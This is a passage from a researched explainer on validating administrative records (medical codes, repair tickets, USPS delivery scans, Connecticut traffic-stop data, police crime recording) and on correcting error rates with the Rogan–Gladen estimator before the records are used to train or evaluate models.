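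Other diagnoses have quite different error rates. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 validation studies, nearly all from rich countries. In the middle half of the studies, sensitivity ranged from 44% to 91% and positive predictive value from 59% to 91%. The middle half of the sensitivity figures ranged from 70% to almost 100% for cancers and from 18% to 94% for hormonal, nutritional and metabolic diseases, though only seven studies measured sensitivity for the second group. Campbell and colleagues warn that AI models trained on such diagnosis codes may inherit and amplify the errors.

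What is being recorded explains some of the variation. Whether a surgeon removed a prostate is a yes-or-no fact, and Everhov and colleagues found a median positive predictive value of 97% for surgical procedures in the Swedish register, against 84% for diagnoses. Broad categories are also more accurate than narrow ones. In one Swedish study, 96% of patients with any dementia code had dementia, but only 64% of those with an Alzheimer's code had Alzheimer's. By analogy, "technician visited" is likely to be a more accurate field than "boiler repaired", and "heating fault" more accurate than "faulty expansion vessel".

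Software can also cause false positives. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, reviewed charts for 23 conditions at the University of California, Los Angeles. Many electronic record systems make doctors enter a diagnosis with every order, and there is no code to show that a doctor is only checking for a condition. Some patients had a code for osteoporosis only because a doctor had ordered a test for it. A ticket system that makes technicians choose a fault before ordering a part may collect wrong diagnoses in the same way.

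The positive predictive values in that study ranged from 63% for an overactive thyroid to 100% for several conditions, but each figure came from about 20 charts. Even if a code is correct in all 20 charts, the lower bound of the Wilson interval is 84%, so as many as one code in six could be wrong.

Under the RECORD reporting guideline, researchers should state exactly which codes they used and how they or others validated them. In 2011, Benchimol and colleagues adapted STARD, a guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, for validation studies of administrative health data. Researchers still often leave out important details. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* scored 19 validation studies on a 35-item checklist based partly on the adapted STARD guideline. The median study reported 56% of the items, and eight studies did not describe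 how they chose their sample. A buyer of company records could use the same checklist to question a seller who promises that an archive is "95% accurate". The buyer should ask what the 95% measures, who checked the records, and whether the checkers had already seen the recorded status.

### Estimating the true success rate

Once the desk knows its error rates, it can correct a success rate without checking every ticket. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Tickets marked "resolved" consist of real repairs that technicians recorded correctly and failures that they recorded as successes, so

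recorded share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (recorded share − false positive rate) ÷ J.

The desk recorded 80% of its tickets as resolved, so the true share is (0.80 − 0.387) ÷ 0.598, or 69%. This necessarily matches the 69,000 fixed faults in the table, because the error rates came from the same table.

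The formula can estimate how many new tickets were really resolved. Suppose technicians mark 84% of next quarter's tickets "resolved". If they record their work as accurately as before, the true share is about 76%. The recorded share has risen by four points, but the true share has risen by nearly seven, because technicians would have marked some of the newly repaired tickets "resolved" even without a repair.

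But the recorded share could also reach 84% without a single extra repair. This would happen if technicians still fixed 69% of faults but closed more of the failures, raising the false positive rate from 38.7% to 51.6%. Only a new sample can distinguish more repairs from more false closures, because the status column shows 84% in both cases.

Dividing by J also magnifies uncertainty. An error of one point in the recorded share becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate when J is 0.60, and ten points when J is 0.10. When J is zero, the formula cannot be used, because the record gives no information about the outcome. The formula can also give impossible estimates, such as −6% for a branch that marked 35% of its tickets "resolved" if the main desk's error rates are used. Such a result suggests that those rates are wrong for that branch.

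*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The repair desk would have a similar problem if it rang 590 tenants with "resolved" tickets and only 10 with "unresolved" ones.

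### Error rates from another place or time

The errors in a random sample of the company's own records plausibly match those in the rest of the data, as *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* explains. Borrowing error rates from another branch or a published study can save money, but it is much less certain that those rates match.

The sepsis figures show how far off an estimate can be when one hospital's sensitivity is applied to all ten German hospitals. With the average error rates for all ten, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the coded share of 1.4% to 3.5%, close to the 3.3% that the chart review found. Using the lowest hospital's sensitivity of 10.7% would have given about 11%, and using the highest hospital's 58.5% would have given about 2%.

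Error rates also change over time within one place. *Administrative health data validity* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital codes with charts in Calgary for 17 conditions, using similar methods in 2003, 2015 and 2022. The lowest sensitivity for any condition was 39.6% in 2003, 1.3% in 2015 and 3.0% in 2022. Codes for some conditions, including diabetes, stayed fairly accurate. Pan and colleagues suspect that the declines occurred because coders had more patients and less time for each. Records can get worse without a new bonus or target, so a company should repeat the check even when its incentives have not changed.

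The same problem has appeared in AI evaluation, where developers often have one language model grade another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the grades with the Rogan–Gladen formula. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a developer measures the grader's error rates on one model and applies them to another. On biology questions, Mistral Large as the grader had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Using the same error rates for both models on those questions could make the more accurate one appear worse, with an interval that seemed to rule out the true result.

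Anyone comparing two branches, or comparing an agent with the dispatchers it is meant to replace, should therefore check a sample of records from each. Fiedler points out that this removes part of the saving that made shared error rates attractive. Once several checks have shown that the rates are stable, sharing them may be reasonable.

### Biased samples and unreliable references

Many studies check only the positive records, because these are easier to find and the cases are rare. *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and birth records*, a study of Japanese insurance claims for children, did this and could report only positive predictive values. If the repair desk had called only tenants with "resolved" tickets, it would have learned that 15% of those tickets were false closures, but it could not have calculated the false positive rate. That rate also depends on how many of the "unresolved"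 faults really remained. It would be 37.5% if all of them did and 54.5% if half did.

Kang and colleagues checked for missed cases, but they used the charts of patients they had already selected for having some other condition. These patients may see doctors more often than most, which gives the doctors more chances to enter the right code.

Checking suspicious tickets more often than others inflates the estimated rate of false closures unless the desk corrects for it. Suppose that 8,000 of the desk's 80,000 "resolved" tickets were followed by another call from the same address within two weeks. Callers check 200 of these and find 150 false closures, then check 200 of the other 72,000 and find 17. Adding the two samples together gives a false closure rate of 42%, which is far too high. Scaling each sample to its own group gives about 6,000 plus 6,100 false closures, or 15% of all the tickets.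 The desk can check more of the suspicious tickets as long as it knows what fraction of each group it checked. It also has to check some of the tickets without a repeat call, because they include about half of the false closures.

Tenants who don't answer can also bias the result. If the desk had to ring 500 tenants with "resolved" tickets to get its 400 answers, the true share of false closures among the 500 could be anything from 12% (if all 100 silent tenants had working boilers) to 32% (if none did). People who have given up on the repair desk might well ignore its calls. Visiting a few of the silent tenants would narrow the range more than reaching another hundred who readily answer the phone.

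A more serious mistake is to check the record against a reference that somebody copied from it. If the checkers read the technicians' notes instead of calling tenants, they might catch only 10 of the 60 false closures, because a technician who closed a ticket falsely probably wrote a note to match. They would then report that 2.5% of "resolved" tickets were wrong and put the false positive rate at 9.5% instead of 38.7%. The inspectors at Phoenix avoided this mistake by checking the schedulers' dates against patients' medical records.

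Even in a careful study, it is hard to make the reference standard completely independent of the records being checked. Schwarzkopf and colleagues hid the billing codes from their reviewers but could not hide diagnosis codes that doctors had written in the charts. Campbell and colleagues judged that 45% of the studies in their review had a high risk of bias in the reference standard. In many hospitals the chart and the code also share a source, so a disease that no doctor noticed will be missing from both.

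An independent reference can also be wrong. A tenant may honestly say that the boiler works three days before a slow leak empties it again. If the calls missed 20 such failures among the 400 "resolved" tickets, the sample actually contained 80 false closures, or 20%. The false positive rate would then be about 46%, and making more calls at the same point in time would not reveal it. The desk could call again after a month, or send someone with a gauge to check a small random subset and compare the results.

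Researchers can correct the checkers' errors with the same formula they use for the records. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a 2026 study of vibration alarms on industrial machines, the people who reviewed the recordings behind the alarms had a false positive rate of 58% in a blind test on especially difficult cases. The researchers therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to the reviewers' verdicts, separately for each group of recordings. They assumed false positive rates of 5% to 10% where the faults were easy to hear and 15% to 30% where many cases were difficult. Using ranges is sensible because nobody knew the reviewers' exact error rate for every group.

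Sometimes no source is accurate enough to serve as a reference. *Sensitivity and specificity of International Classification of Diseases algorithms (ICD-9 and ICD-10)*, a review of codes for opioid overdoses, instead used latent class models, which estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect sources. The usual version assumes that the sources' errors are independent. The repair desk might combine the ticket status with the tenant's later calls and the boiler's gas consumption. The technician's note would add very little, because the technician also wrote the status.

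## Checking delivery scans against location and time

The repair desk could check only 600 of its 100,000 tickets because each check required a phone call. A parcel carrier can check most of its delivery records by computer, because modern scanners save the time and usually the position of each scan. If a driver scanned a parcel as "Delivered" inside the depot, something is wrong with the record, but the parcel may still have been delivered properly.

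### The scan that stops the clock

When US postal carriers reach an address, they scan the parcel with a handheld device and choose a code. The code may be "Delivered" or a reason for failure, such as "Receptacle Blocked" or "No Secure Location Available". The Postal Service calls this a stop-the-clock scan because it generally measures its speed from when it accepts a parcel to the first such scan, even if that scan records a failed attempt.

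Carriers are supposed to scan packages at the delivery address, according to *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017), a nationwide audit by the US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General. A few scan codes are meant to be used at the depot, for instance when a customer rents a post office box or asks the post office to hold parcels during a holiday.

Other depot scans break the rule even though the parcel arrived. The auditors visited 12 depots and found that carriers whose scanners had failed on the street often photographed the barcodes with their own phones, then scanned the photographs in the evening. Carriers could enter the true delivery time manually on the scanners, but the Postal Service counted manual entries as failures when scoring a depot's performance. The "Delivered" status was correct in these cases, but the recorded time and place were wrong. At five depots, carriers scanned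 large batches of parcels for a single address before setting out, so the parcels were recorded as delivered hours early.

Each evening, managers received a list of parcels that had gone out but had no stop-the-clock scan. At seven of the 12 depots, carriers and supervisors cleared undelivered parcels from the list by entering false scans. The "Delivery Delay" code notified customers that a parcel was late without stopping the clock, but supervisors at six depots did not use it. Some had never heard of it, and officials in one district thought it would encourage carriers to leave parcels undelivered. In a letter to senators, an official from the inspector general's office wrote that "parcels were scanned as undeliverable to stop the clock", according to FreightWaves' *USPS responds to claims of its handling of late mail*.

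### From Chicago to the whole country

The first of these audits, USPS OIG's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2016), began with a tip about falsified scans in Chicago, which customers' posts on social media seemed to confirm. Auditors used scan data to pick 30 of the district's 48 depots and examined 15.4 million parcels from October 2014 to July 2015. They found that 10,181 parcels, or about one in 1,500, had been scanned as "Delivered" before the carrier left the depot.

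The auditors could not classify another 71,434 parcels, which staff had scanned before the carrier left or after the carrier returned. Some belonged to customers who collect their mail from the depot, and these parcels had no separate code. A further 296,219 scans had no recorded position. If all of these doubtful scans were false, the share of false scans would rise from 0.07% to about 2.5%.

For the nationwide audit, USPS OIG started with 2 billion scans from July to December 2016 and applied two filters. The first kept scans made between 7 p.m. and the carrier's departure the next morning, except those with codes that belong at the depot, which left 25.5 million scans. The second used GPS positions to separate scans made at a depot from those made elsewhere.

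The auditors did not question the about 15.3 million scans made away from the depot, but they judged the 1.9 million depot scans improper. Of the depot scans, 71% were coded "Delivered" and 17% "No Secure Location Available". The other 8.3 million scans had no location data, mostly because carriers had used an older scanner without GPS.

Postal managers objected that a scan just after the "Out for Delivery" entry might occur while a carrier was loading the van. They also argued that the auditors should have compared the improper scans with all 2 billion scans. The 1.9 million improper scans were 7% of the night-time scans but only 0.09% of the total. Neither figure is the rate of false deliveries, because both include parcels that customers did receive. The 7% also comes from hours when improper scans were especially likely, and the 0.09% assumes that every daytime scan was proper, although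 nobody checked.

The managers agreed to keep reminding staff of the rules. They partly agreed to develop a warning on the scanner and to improve the reports that track depot scans, with target dates in 2018.

### Parcels still in the building

USPS OIG's *Mail Delivery and Customer Service Operations* (2021) covers nine depots in Baltimore. Two members of Congress had asked for reviews after constituents complained. Auditors visited the depots in June 2021 and picked 409 parcels by judgement, some from carriers' workstations and some from the shelves where parcels wait for collection, then looked up their scans.

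They found errors for 172 parcels (42%). Carriers made the stop-the-clock scan away from the address for 66 parcels and made no such scan for 55. Another 46 were marked "Delivered" while still in the depot, and five had smaller errors.

None of the 409 parcels had reached its customer, but the records showed 46 of them (11%) as delivered. That is the closest figure to a false positive rate, though a random sample might give quite a different one. The auditors chose the parcels by hand in depots with many complaints, and parcels that staff had forgotten were more likely to still be there. Of the 199 parcels awaiting collection, 77 were past their return date, one by 472 days. At the carriers' workstations, the share of parcels with errors ranged from 24 of 28 at one depot to three of 30 at another.

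Depot managers also had to report how much mail stayed behind each day. The auditors counted about 972,457 delayed pieces, but managers had reported 200,817 the day before the visits. Three depots had reported none, including Dundalk, where the auditors found 163,810. Part of the gap arose because some managers misunderstood what to report and left out mail still delayed from earlier days. Only 108 of the delayed pieces were parcels, which staff said were the priority each day.

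Local management agreed with all the findings and promised daily photo or video evidence of delayed mail at depots with problems. Auditors returned to the Baltimore area in April 2026 and found problems with delivery and property conditions at the four depots they visited, according to USPS OIG's *Maryland District*.

### Messages that nobody entered

A tracking message can be wrong even if every employee follows the rules. In USPS OIG's *Package Tracking Messaging* (2023), auditors compared 500 parcels in 25 states with the messages on the Postal Service's website. For 318 parcels (64%), the message did not match where or when the auditors saw the parcel. The auditors chose the parcels by judgement, so 64% is not a national rate.

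In 163 cases the message was "Out for Delivery" while the parcel was still at the post office. Software generates this message shortly after an employee scans the parcel on arrival there, on the assumption that it will leave soon. All 163 parcels were delivered that day, so the prediction was good. But a developer who treated the message as a departure time would teach an agent that vans leave earlier than they do. Management rejected the word "unreliable" but agreed to explain the message to customers.

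### The audits of 2025

In August 2025, auditors visited two branches in a California district, both with more delivery inquiries per route than the district average. USPS OIG's *Encino Branch, Encino, CA* (2025) reports that at the first branch, they checked all 27 parcels at the carriers' workstations and found improper scans for 21. For 19 of these, carriers had entered "Held at post office at customer's request" and then, seconds later, "Delivered". The auditors also found 534 improper scans at the depot in the data for April to June, 80% of them "Delivered".

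USPS OIG's *Sherman Oaks Branch, Sherman Oaks, CA* (2025) describes the second visit, which found problems with 15 of 30 parcels. Eight had the same two codes in the opposite order, "Delivered" and then "Held". Managers at both branches said carriers had been following instructions, but neither branch could produce those instructions in writing. The Postal Service agreed with both findings.

A developer who keeps only the last status for each parcel would wrongly count the 19 held parcels at Encino as delivered, but correctly count the eight at Sherman Oaks as held. Keeping only the first status would instead miscount the Sherman Oaks parcels and get the Encino ones right. The developer needs the whole sequence of scans and someone who can explain it.

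USPS OIG's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) provides the best evidence of change over time. Auditors had found scanning problems at all 72 depots they visited in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. By the last quarter of fiscal 2024, depot scans had fallen at 58 of them compared with the three months before the auditors' last visit. The audits may have helped, but the auditors had concentrated on poorly performing depots, and a depot picked during a bad quarter often looks better later anyway. A comparison with similar depots that had no audit would show how much of the improvement came from the audits.

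Carriers nationwide still made about 1.1 million stop-the-clock scans at their depots in February 2025. An earlier count found 1.9 million in six months of 2016, but it covered only evenings, nights and early mornings, so the two figures are not evidence of a sharp rise.

Auditors also revisited 21 of the 72 depots in early 2025 and found 133,863 delayed pieces of mail, of which managers had reported 37,392. Management disagreed with this finding and the one about scans, and objected that the auditors had chosen weak depots. The auditors responded with national data. On one Monday in March 2025, only 4,507 of 18,379 depots reported any delayed mail, which the auditors thought was too few to be accurate. A year earlier, 608 depots had reported any. Recorded delays rose from about 960,000 pieces to 2.8 million between those two days, but much of the increase may come from better reporting.

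### Private carriers

Private carriers have similar problems. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2026) studied 852 delivery agents at an Indian firm who handled nearly 2.9 million parcels in 2019. Agents who failed to deliver a parcel had to pick a reason in an app, and some picked "customer unavailable" without going to the address. The firm identified these false reports by checking the agent's location at the time and the record of calls to the customer.

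Nearly all the delivery agents (98.3%) gave a false reason at least once. How often they did so is less clear. The paper reports a rate of 1.77% of parcels, but its daily averages of 2.7 false reasons and 63 parcels imply about 4%.

Delivery agents could honestly enter "not attempted", but managers reprimanded them for it in front of their colleagues. A false reason might go unnoticed, especially if the parcel arrived the next day, so agents tended to falsify entries for parcels they expected to deliver easily. Money was not the main motive, since the agents earned a fixed salary with a very small bonus.

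In other cases the company itself may gain from false records. UPS agreed in 2015 to pay $25 million to settle allegations about overnight parcels for federal agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Parcel Service Agrees to Settle Alleged Civil False Claims Act Violations*. The government alleged that from 2004 to 2014 UPS knowingly recorded false delivery times and used codes such as "customer not in" to excuse late deliveries, which kept customers from claiming refunds. There was no finding of liability. A buyer of delivery data should ask whether late deliveries cost the seller money, because if they do, the seller has less reason to look for records that hide them.

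### A procedure for checking scans

A developer should first set aside scan codes for events that happen at the depot and confirm that the time column shows when each scan was made. Some scanners upload their data only when the carrier returns, so upload times can make real deliveries spread over a day look like false ones recorded all at once.

Next, the developer draws the depot's outline on a map and marks every scan inside it. For the other scans, the developer measures the distance to the delivery address and flags those beyond a threshold.

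Errors in both the GPS reading and the mapped address complicate the choice of threshold. USPS OIG noted in 2017 that GPS devices typically need signals from seven or eight satellites to fix a position within 10 metres, and that buildings, trees or even clothing can block those signals. The address may also be mapped in the wrong place. *GenHAR* (2026), which presents a system for recognizing couriers' movements, describes 100 metres as a widely used standard for the accuracy of address locations. Using the system to infer addresses' positions put 93.3% of them within that distance. With a 100-metre threshold, a courier at the right door with a perfect GPS signal would still trigger a false alarm at about 7% of those addresses.

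If the map positions come from past scans, they may also reflect where couriers habitually scan. When a courier always scans a street's parcels from a van at the corner, the inferred positions of those addresses will shift towards the corner and the scans will look accurate. *GenHAR* suggests discarding positions that couriers reported while driving, but this would not remove positions reported from a parked van.

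An invented carrier shows how the threshold affects the results. It has 10,000 "Delivered" scans with recorded positions, of which 9,800 are true (7,800 for houses and 2,000 for flats) and 200 are false. Drivers made 120 of the false scans at a distant depot, 60 from vans at least 150 metres from the address, and 20 at the address before driving off with the parcel. The true scans for flats often look false because the parcel room is far from the building's position on the map.

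| Flag scans beyond | True scans flagged, houses | True scans flagged, flats | False scans flagged | Share of flags that are false scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 156 | 600 | 180 | 19% |
| 100 metres | 39 | 240 | 180 | 39% |
| 300 metres | 8 | 20 | 140 | 83% |
| 100 metres for houses, 300 for flats | 39 | 20 | 166 | 74% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 100 metres removes most of the false alarms without missing any more false scans. At 300 metres, the carrier misses 40 of the false scans made from vans. A separate threshold for flats is probably the best choice here, because it removes 220 of the false alarms at 100 metres and misses only 14 more false scans. No threshold catches the 20 false scans that drivers made at the address. A real carrier would not know these counts in advance, so it would have to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged scans.

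Bursts of scans are another useful sign that parcels were not delivered as recorded. In 2017 the Postal Service's own monitoring report listed stop-the-clock scans before 8 a.m. or after 4 p.m., scans of more than two parcels by one device, and scans across three routes at the same time. Some of these patterns have legitimate explanations. Of the 4,088 scans made at one depot, 2,383 were for a single customer, so counting addresses is better than counting parcels.

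Blocks of flats also cause false alarms when a check looks for repeated positions. *Wrong yet Confident* (2026) uses the records of 32,019 validated food deliveries in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, which have only 24,501 different positions. Some households lived in the same building or shared an access point, and some people collected their food at the vehicle. A rule that flagged every repeated position would have falsely flagged at least 7,518 deliveries, or 23%.

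Calculating the speed between addresses avoids many false alarms. A driver who scans parcels for twelve houses along 600 metres of road within 40 seconds would have to average 54 km/h without stopping. If all twelve parcels were for one building, the check wouldn't flag the scans, because they require no travel between addresses.

Finally, the developer should join the scans to later records. If someone scans a parcel at the depot the day after it was marked "Delivered", the first scan was probably false, unless the customer sent the parcel back. A complaint is also good evidence of a false scan, but the lack of one is weak evidence of a delivery, since the couriers Arora and colleagues studied avoided making false entries for parcels likely to cause complaints. For a failed attempt, the developer can check whether the courier phoned the customer and how quickly the next attempt succeeded.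 Parcels with a false reason for the failure took a median of 4.15 minutes to deliver on a later attempt, compared with 5.25 minutes for those with a genuine one. The difference is too small to identify a single false entry, but it might help to identify a courier who makes many.

Scans without a position need a separate group. They made up a third of the night-time scans in the nationwide audit, and the developer cannot assume that they are accurate. But deleting them would leave too few deliveries to flats in the agent's training data, because tall buildings block GPS signals.

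## Checking police records against a second source

Most records, unlike delivery scans, don't include a location that a computer can check, so the easiest way to check many of them is to look for the same events in another system. Auditors have publicly checked police records this way. Software companies have also trained prediction models on police records, and researchers have studied the effects.

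### Two records of one traffic stop

When a Connecticut state trooper gives a driver a ticket, the event should appear in two systems. The ticket goes to the state courts' Centralized Infractions Bureau. The trooper also reports the stop, including the driver's race, ethnicity and gender, to a database the state uses to look for racial profiling.

In 2018 internal investigators found that four troopers had invented hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, pay rises, promotions and special vehicles, CT Mirror reports. The troopers made up stops and drivers and reported them to the profiling database, but no driver received a fake ticket. The public learned of this only in 2022, from Hearst Connecticut Media.

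The Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, which analyses the database, then checked whether other troopers had done the same. Its analysts compared more than 800,000 infractions reported by 1,301 troopers between 2014 and 2021 with the courts' tickets. They called an infraction "overreported" if it had no matching ticket, and a ticket "underreported" if it had no matching entry in the profiling database.

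The audit, published in June 2023, found at least 25,966 overreported records, or 3.2%. The count rose to 58,553 with certain further criteria, according to the Associated Press article *Connecticut troopers falsified data on traffic stops reported to racial profiling board*. There were also at least 16,000 underreported records, or 2.4%, between 2015 and 2021, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont.

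The overreported records were more likely to describe white drivers, and the underreported ones to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Both errors make racial disparities look smaller. Suppose troopers stop 1,000 drivers, 200 of them Black. If they add 50 invented white drivers to the records and leave out 30 of the Black drivers, the recorded Black share falls from 20% to 16.7%. The same number of errors, spread in proportion to each group's share of stops, would have left it at 20%.

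The auditors called a record "false" if it failed every test they had devised for linking it to a real ticket, including tests that accepted weak links. They did not try to establish intent, and they noted in their report that only a formal investigation could confirm wrongdoing. The Northeastern Global News headline, *Connecticut State Police issued 26,000 fake traffic tickets over eight years*, omitted this caveat and described the unmatched records as fake.

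### From unmatched to false

In July 2023 the governor commissioned an independent review by Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor. Daly's team read internal emails and interviewed officers, according to CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024). The team concluded that 74 of the 81 officers identified by the audit and still in service had probably done nothing wrong on purpose. It referred the other seven (six troopers and a constable) for internal investigation.

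According to News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*, some of the unmatched stops had led to "town tickets" or concerned non-moving violations, neither of which appears in the courts' infractions database. Dispatchers had also made mistakes, and terminals and ticket printers in patrol cars had failed. The table shows that quite different events can produce an unmatched record.

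| What happened | Profiling database | Courts' database | Was there a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trooper invents a stop | Infraction | Nothing | No |
| A trooper enters a verbal warning as an infraction | Infraction | Nothing | Yes, but no ticket |
| A trooper writes a town ticket | Infraction | Nothing | Yes |
| A dispatcher mistypes a detail needed for matching | Infraction without a match | Ticket without a match | Yes |
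| A trooper writes a ticket by hand and the dispatcher never enters the stop | Nothing | Ticket | Yes |

A single typing error can add one to both the overreported and the underreported totals. Daly's report also described a trooper who may have entered warnings as infractions to look more productive. Those entries would inflate the ticket count but still describe real drivers the trooper had stopped.

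Daly's review has weaknesses too. It relied on the state police's own reconciliation of the records, and it did not investigate whether officers had deliberately left stops out, according to CT Mirror. The figure of 74 counts officers, not records, and concerns their intentions, so a trooper whom Daly cleared may still have submitted hundreds of wrong entries through carelessness.

Ken Barone, who co-wrote the audit, stood by its results. He noticed that false reports in the four troopers' unit, Troop E, "disappeared overnight" after the police investigated the four, while those in three other units did not. An investigation would not fix broken printers, so the sudden drop is fairly good evidence that some people in Troop E had been inventing stops. But the investigation might also have made careless troopers more careful.

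The police's internal review added nine officers to Daly's seven (Connecticut Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection, *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data*, 2024). State prosecutors brought no charges (Insurance Journal, *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe*, 2024). By August 2024 the US Department of Justice had closed its investigation, and the governor said that "perhaps six or seven" troopers had falsified records (Connecticut Public, 2024).

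The audit originally found a statistically significant number of discrepancies for 311 troopers in at least one year. A developer who deleted everything those troopers had written would have lost a great deal of accurate work, but deleting only the records of the seven officers Daly referred would have left in most of the careless entries, which can mislead a model as much as invented ones.

Investigating one officer closely can answer questions that matching records leaves unresolved. Investigators in Hartford found that an officer had reported nearly 200 traffic stops that they couldn't verify, and 31 more citations than the officer had issued. The officer admitted falsifying the figures and said it was to avoid disappointing supervisors, according to Connecticut Public (2023).

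### Choosing a matching rule

The gap between 25,966 and 58,553 shows how much an audit's result can depend on its criteria. Suppose the repair desk has 1,000 tickets that say a technician fitted a new valve, and 50 of those tickets are invented. The desk compares all 1,000 with the warehouse's log of valves taken out.

A strict rule that requires the same ticket number in both systems leaves 90 tickets unmatched, of which 50 are invented and 40 have mistyped numbers. A loose rule that accepts any valve the same technician took out that week leaves only 20 unmatched, all invented. The other 30 invented tickets go undetected because they match valves that the technician fitted in other houses.

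The desk can improve the loose rule by letting each valve match only one ticket. If a technician took out five valves and closed six tickets, one ticket is left over. Across the whole desk, this gives the correct total of 50. The rule gives a reasonable estimate of how many tickets are false, but it is a poor guide to which ones, because the software may match an invented ticket to a valve and leave the genuine ticket without one.

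To find out which ones, the desk has to check individual tickets, including some that matched, because a technician can take a valve from the warehouse and never fit it. If the desk tests each of 1,300 technicians for an unusual number of discrepancies at the common 5% significance level, it should expect to flag about 65 by chance.

A shared identifier prevents many of these problems. Connecticut's reforms included mandatory electronic tickets and a ticket number for every infraction in the police records system. The number lets an auditor look for a particular ticket rather than any that resembles it.

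### Crimes that never reached the database

The Connecticut auditors had a list of suspicious entries to examine. When the police fail to record a crime, the crime database has no entry for it, so auditors need another source. Inspectors in England and Wales start from reports to the police and check whether each one led to a crime record when it should have. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, they use the opening code to select a sample of incidents. That code gives the apparent nature of an incident, and the police can replace it with a different closing code after attending.

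The inspectorate, then called HMIC, examined over 8,000 reports of crime from November 2012 to October 2013 and found that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes they should have (*Victims let down by poor crime-recording*). This is the false negative rate, in the terms used for the repair desk. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) gives rates of 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences, and the inspectors found 37 unrecorded rapes.

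The missing 19% came to more than 800,000 crimes a year. For every 81 crimes the police recorded, they left out another 19, so the number missing is the number recorded multiplied by 19/81, or about 0.23. The true total may have been higher, because the inspectors concentrated on incidents where they expected to find crimes and might have missed others filed as antisocial behaviour. This kind of check also cannot find crimes that victims never reported.

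The police can also remove a crime after recording it, if further evidence shows that no crime took place. The inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 for rape. In over 800 cases they found no evidence that anyone had told the victim about the cancellation. A developer who receives only the current version of a database will not see the cancelled records, which is a good reason to ask for deleted entries too.

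The inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation but found little firm evidence of it. They mainly blamed poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. But several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past, and many staff made similar allegations in an online survey but did not come forward with proof. In NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), the police's lead officer on crime recording listed workload and "target culture" among the pressures.

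The sample of 8,000 reports was large enough for a national estimate but not for comparing the 43 forces. An equal split would give each force about 186 reports. If a force recorded 81% of its sample, the 95% interval would run from about 75% to 86%, which is too wide to rank it reliably against most others.

Police forces have since improved their recording, from 80.5% of crimes in 2014 to 94.8% in the year to March 2025, but they still missed more than 285,000 crimes that year, according to The Independent. Harassment, stalking and controlling or coercive behaviour made up 37.9% of the unrecorded violent crime. Forces logged only 78.1% of crimes within 24 hours, according to Police Professional's *Improvements in how forces are recording crime, but too many left unrecorded*.

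Recording accuracy still differs between police forces. Inspectors estimated that Devon and Cornwall Police recorded 90.6% of reported crime and 89.8% of violent offences, according to *Response from the Police & Crime Commissioner of Devon and Cornwall* (2025). The commissioner pointed out that full compliance with the recording rules can take a lot of staff time.

Better recording creates a problem for anyone who trains a model on several years of data. If the number of reported crimes had stayed the same, the rise in the recording rate from 80.5% to 94.8% would have increased recorded crime by about 18%. A model trained without the inspectors' figures would learn that crime had risen, and that it had risen most in areas where recording had improved most.

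### Downgraded offences in New York

Police can also record a crime as a less serious one. HMIC found little of this in England and Wales, where 96% of the crime records it reviewed were classified correctly. New York has had a longer dispute about it. Since 1994 the city's police commanders have had to answer for their precincts' crime figures at regular meetings, under a management system called CompStat. The figures that attract most attention cover seven major felonies, including grand larceny, which generally means the theft of property worth more than $1,000. If an officer values a stolen bicycle at $900 instead of $1,100, the theft becomes a misdemeanour and is not counted in those figures.

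The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired commanders about such practices. More than 100 of the nearly 500 who replied said pressure for lower crime figures had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures, the New York Times reported in 2010. Some described searching eBay for a lower price than the one the victim had given. The police department disputed the findings, questioned the survey's methods and cited outside reviews that had found its figures reliable. A survey like this can establish that downgrading happened, but not how often, because the respondents were retired volunteers and several may have had the same incidents in mind.

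The same year, several officers faced internal charges after a colleague alleged that they had manipulated crime statistics, according to the Associated Press. The colleague, Adrian Schoolcraft, had secretly recorded supervisors in a Brooklyn precinct. An internal police report that became public in 2012 largely supported the allegations, describing both downgraded complaints and complaints that officers had never filed.

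The police commissioner appointed a committee of former federal prosecutors to review the figures, and its 2013 report concluded that misclassification might have an "appreciable effect" on the reported rates of certain crimes. In its regular audits, the department rereads complaint reports to check whether the classification matches the events described. These audits catch an assault filed as harassment if the report mentions a broken arm, but not if the officer left the injury out.

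Independent sources suggest that the long fall in New York's crime was nevertheless real. In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared police counts of murders with the health department's death records, and police counts of car thefts with insurance claims. In both cases the two sources showed similar declines. These are good references because police officers do not write death certificates or insurance claims. But a murder is much harder to downgrade than a stolen bicycle, so the agreement on murders and car thefts is weak evidence that the larceny counts are accurate.

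### Training software on police records
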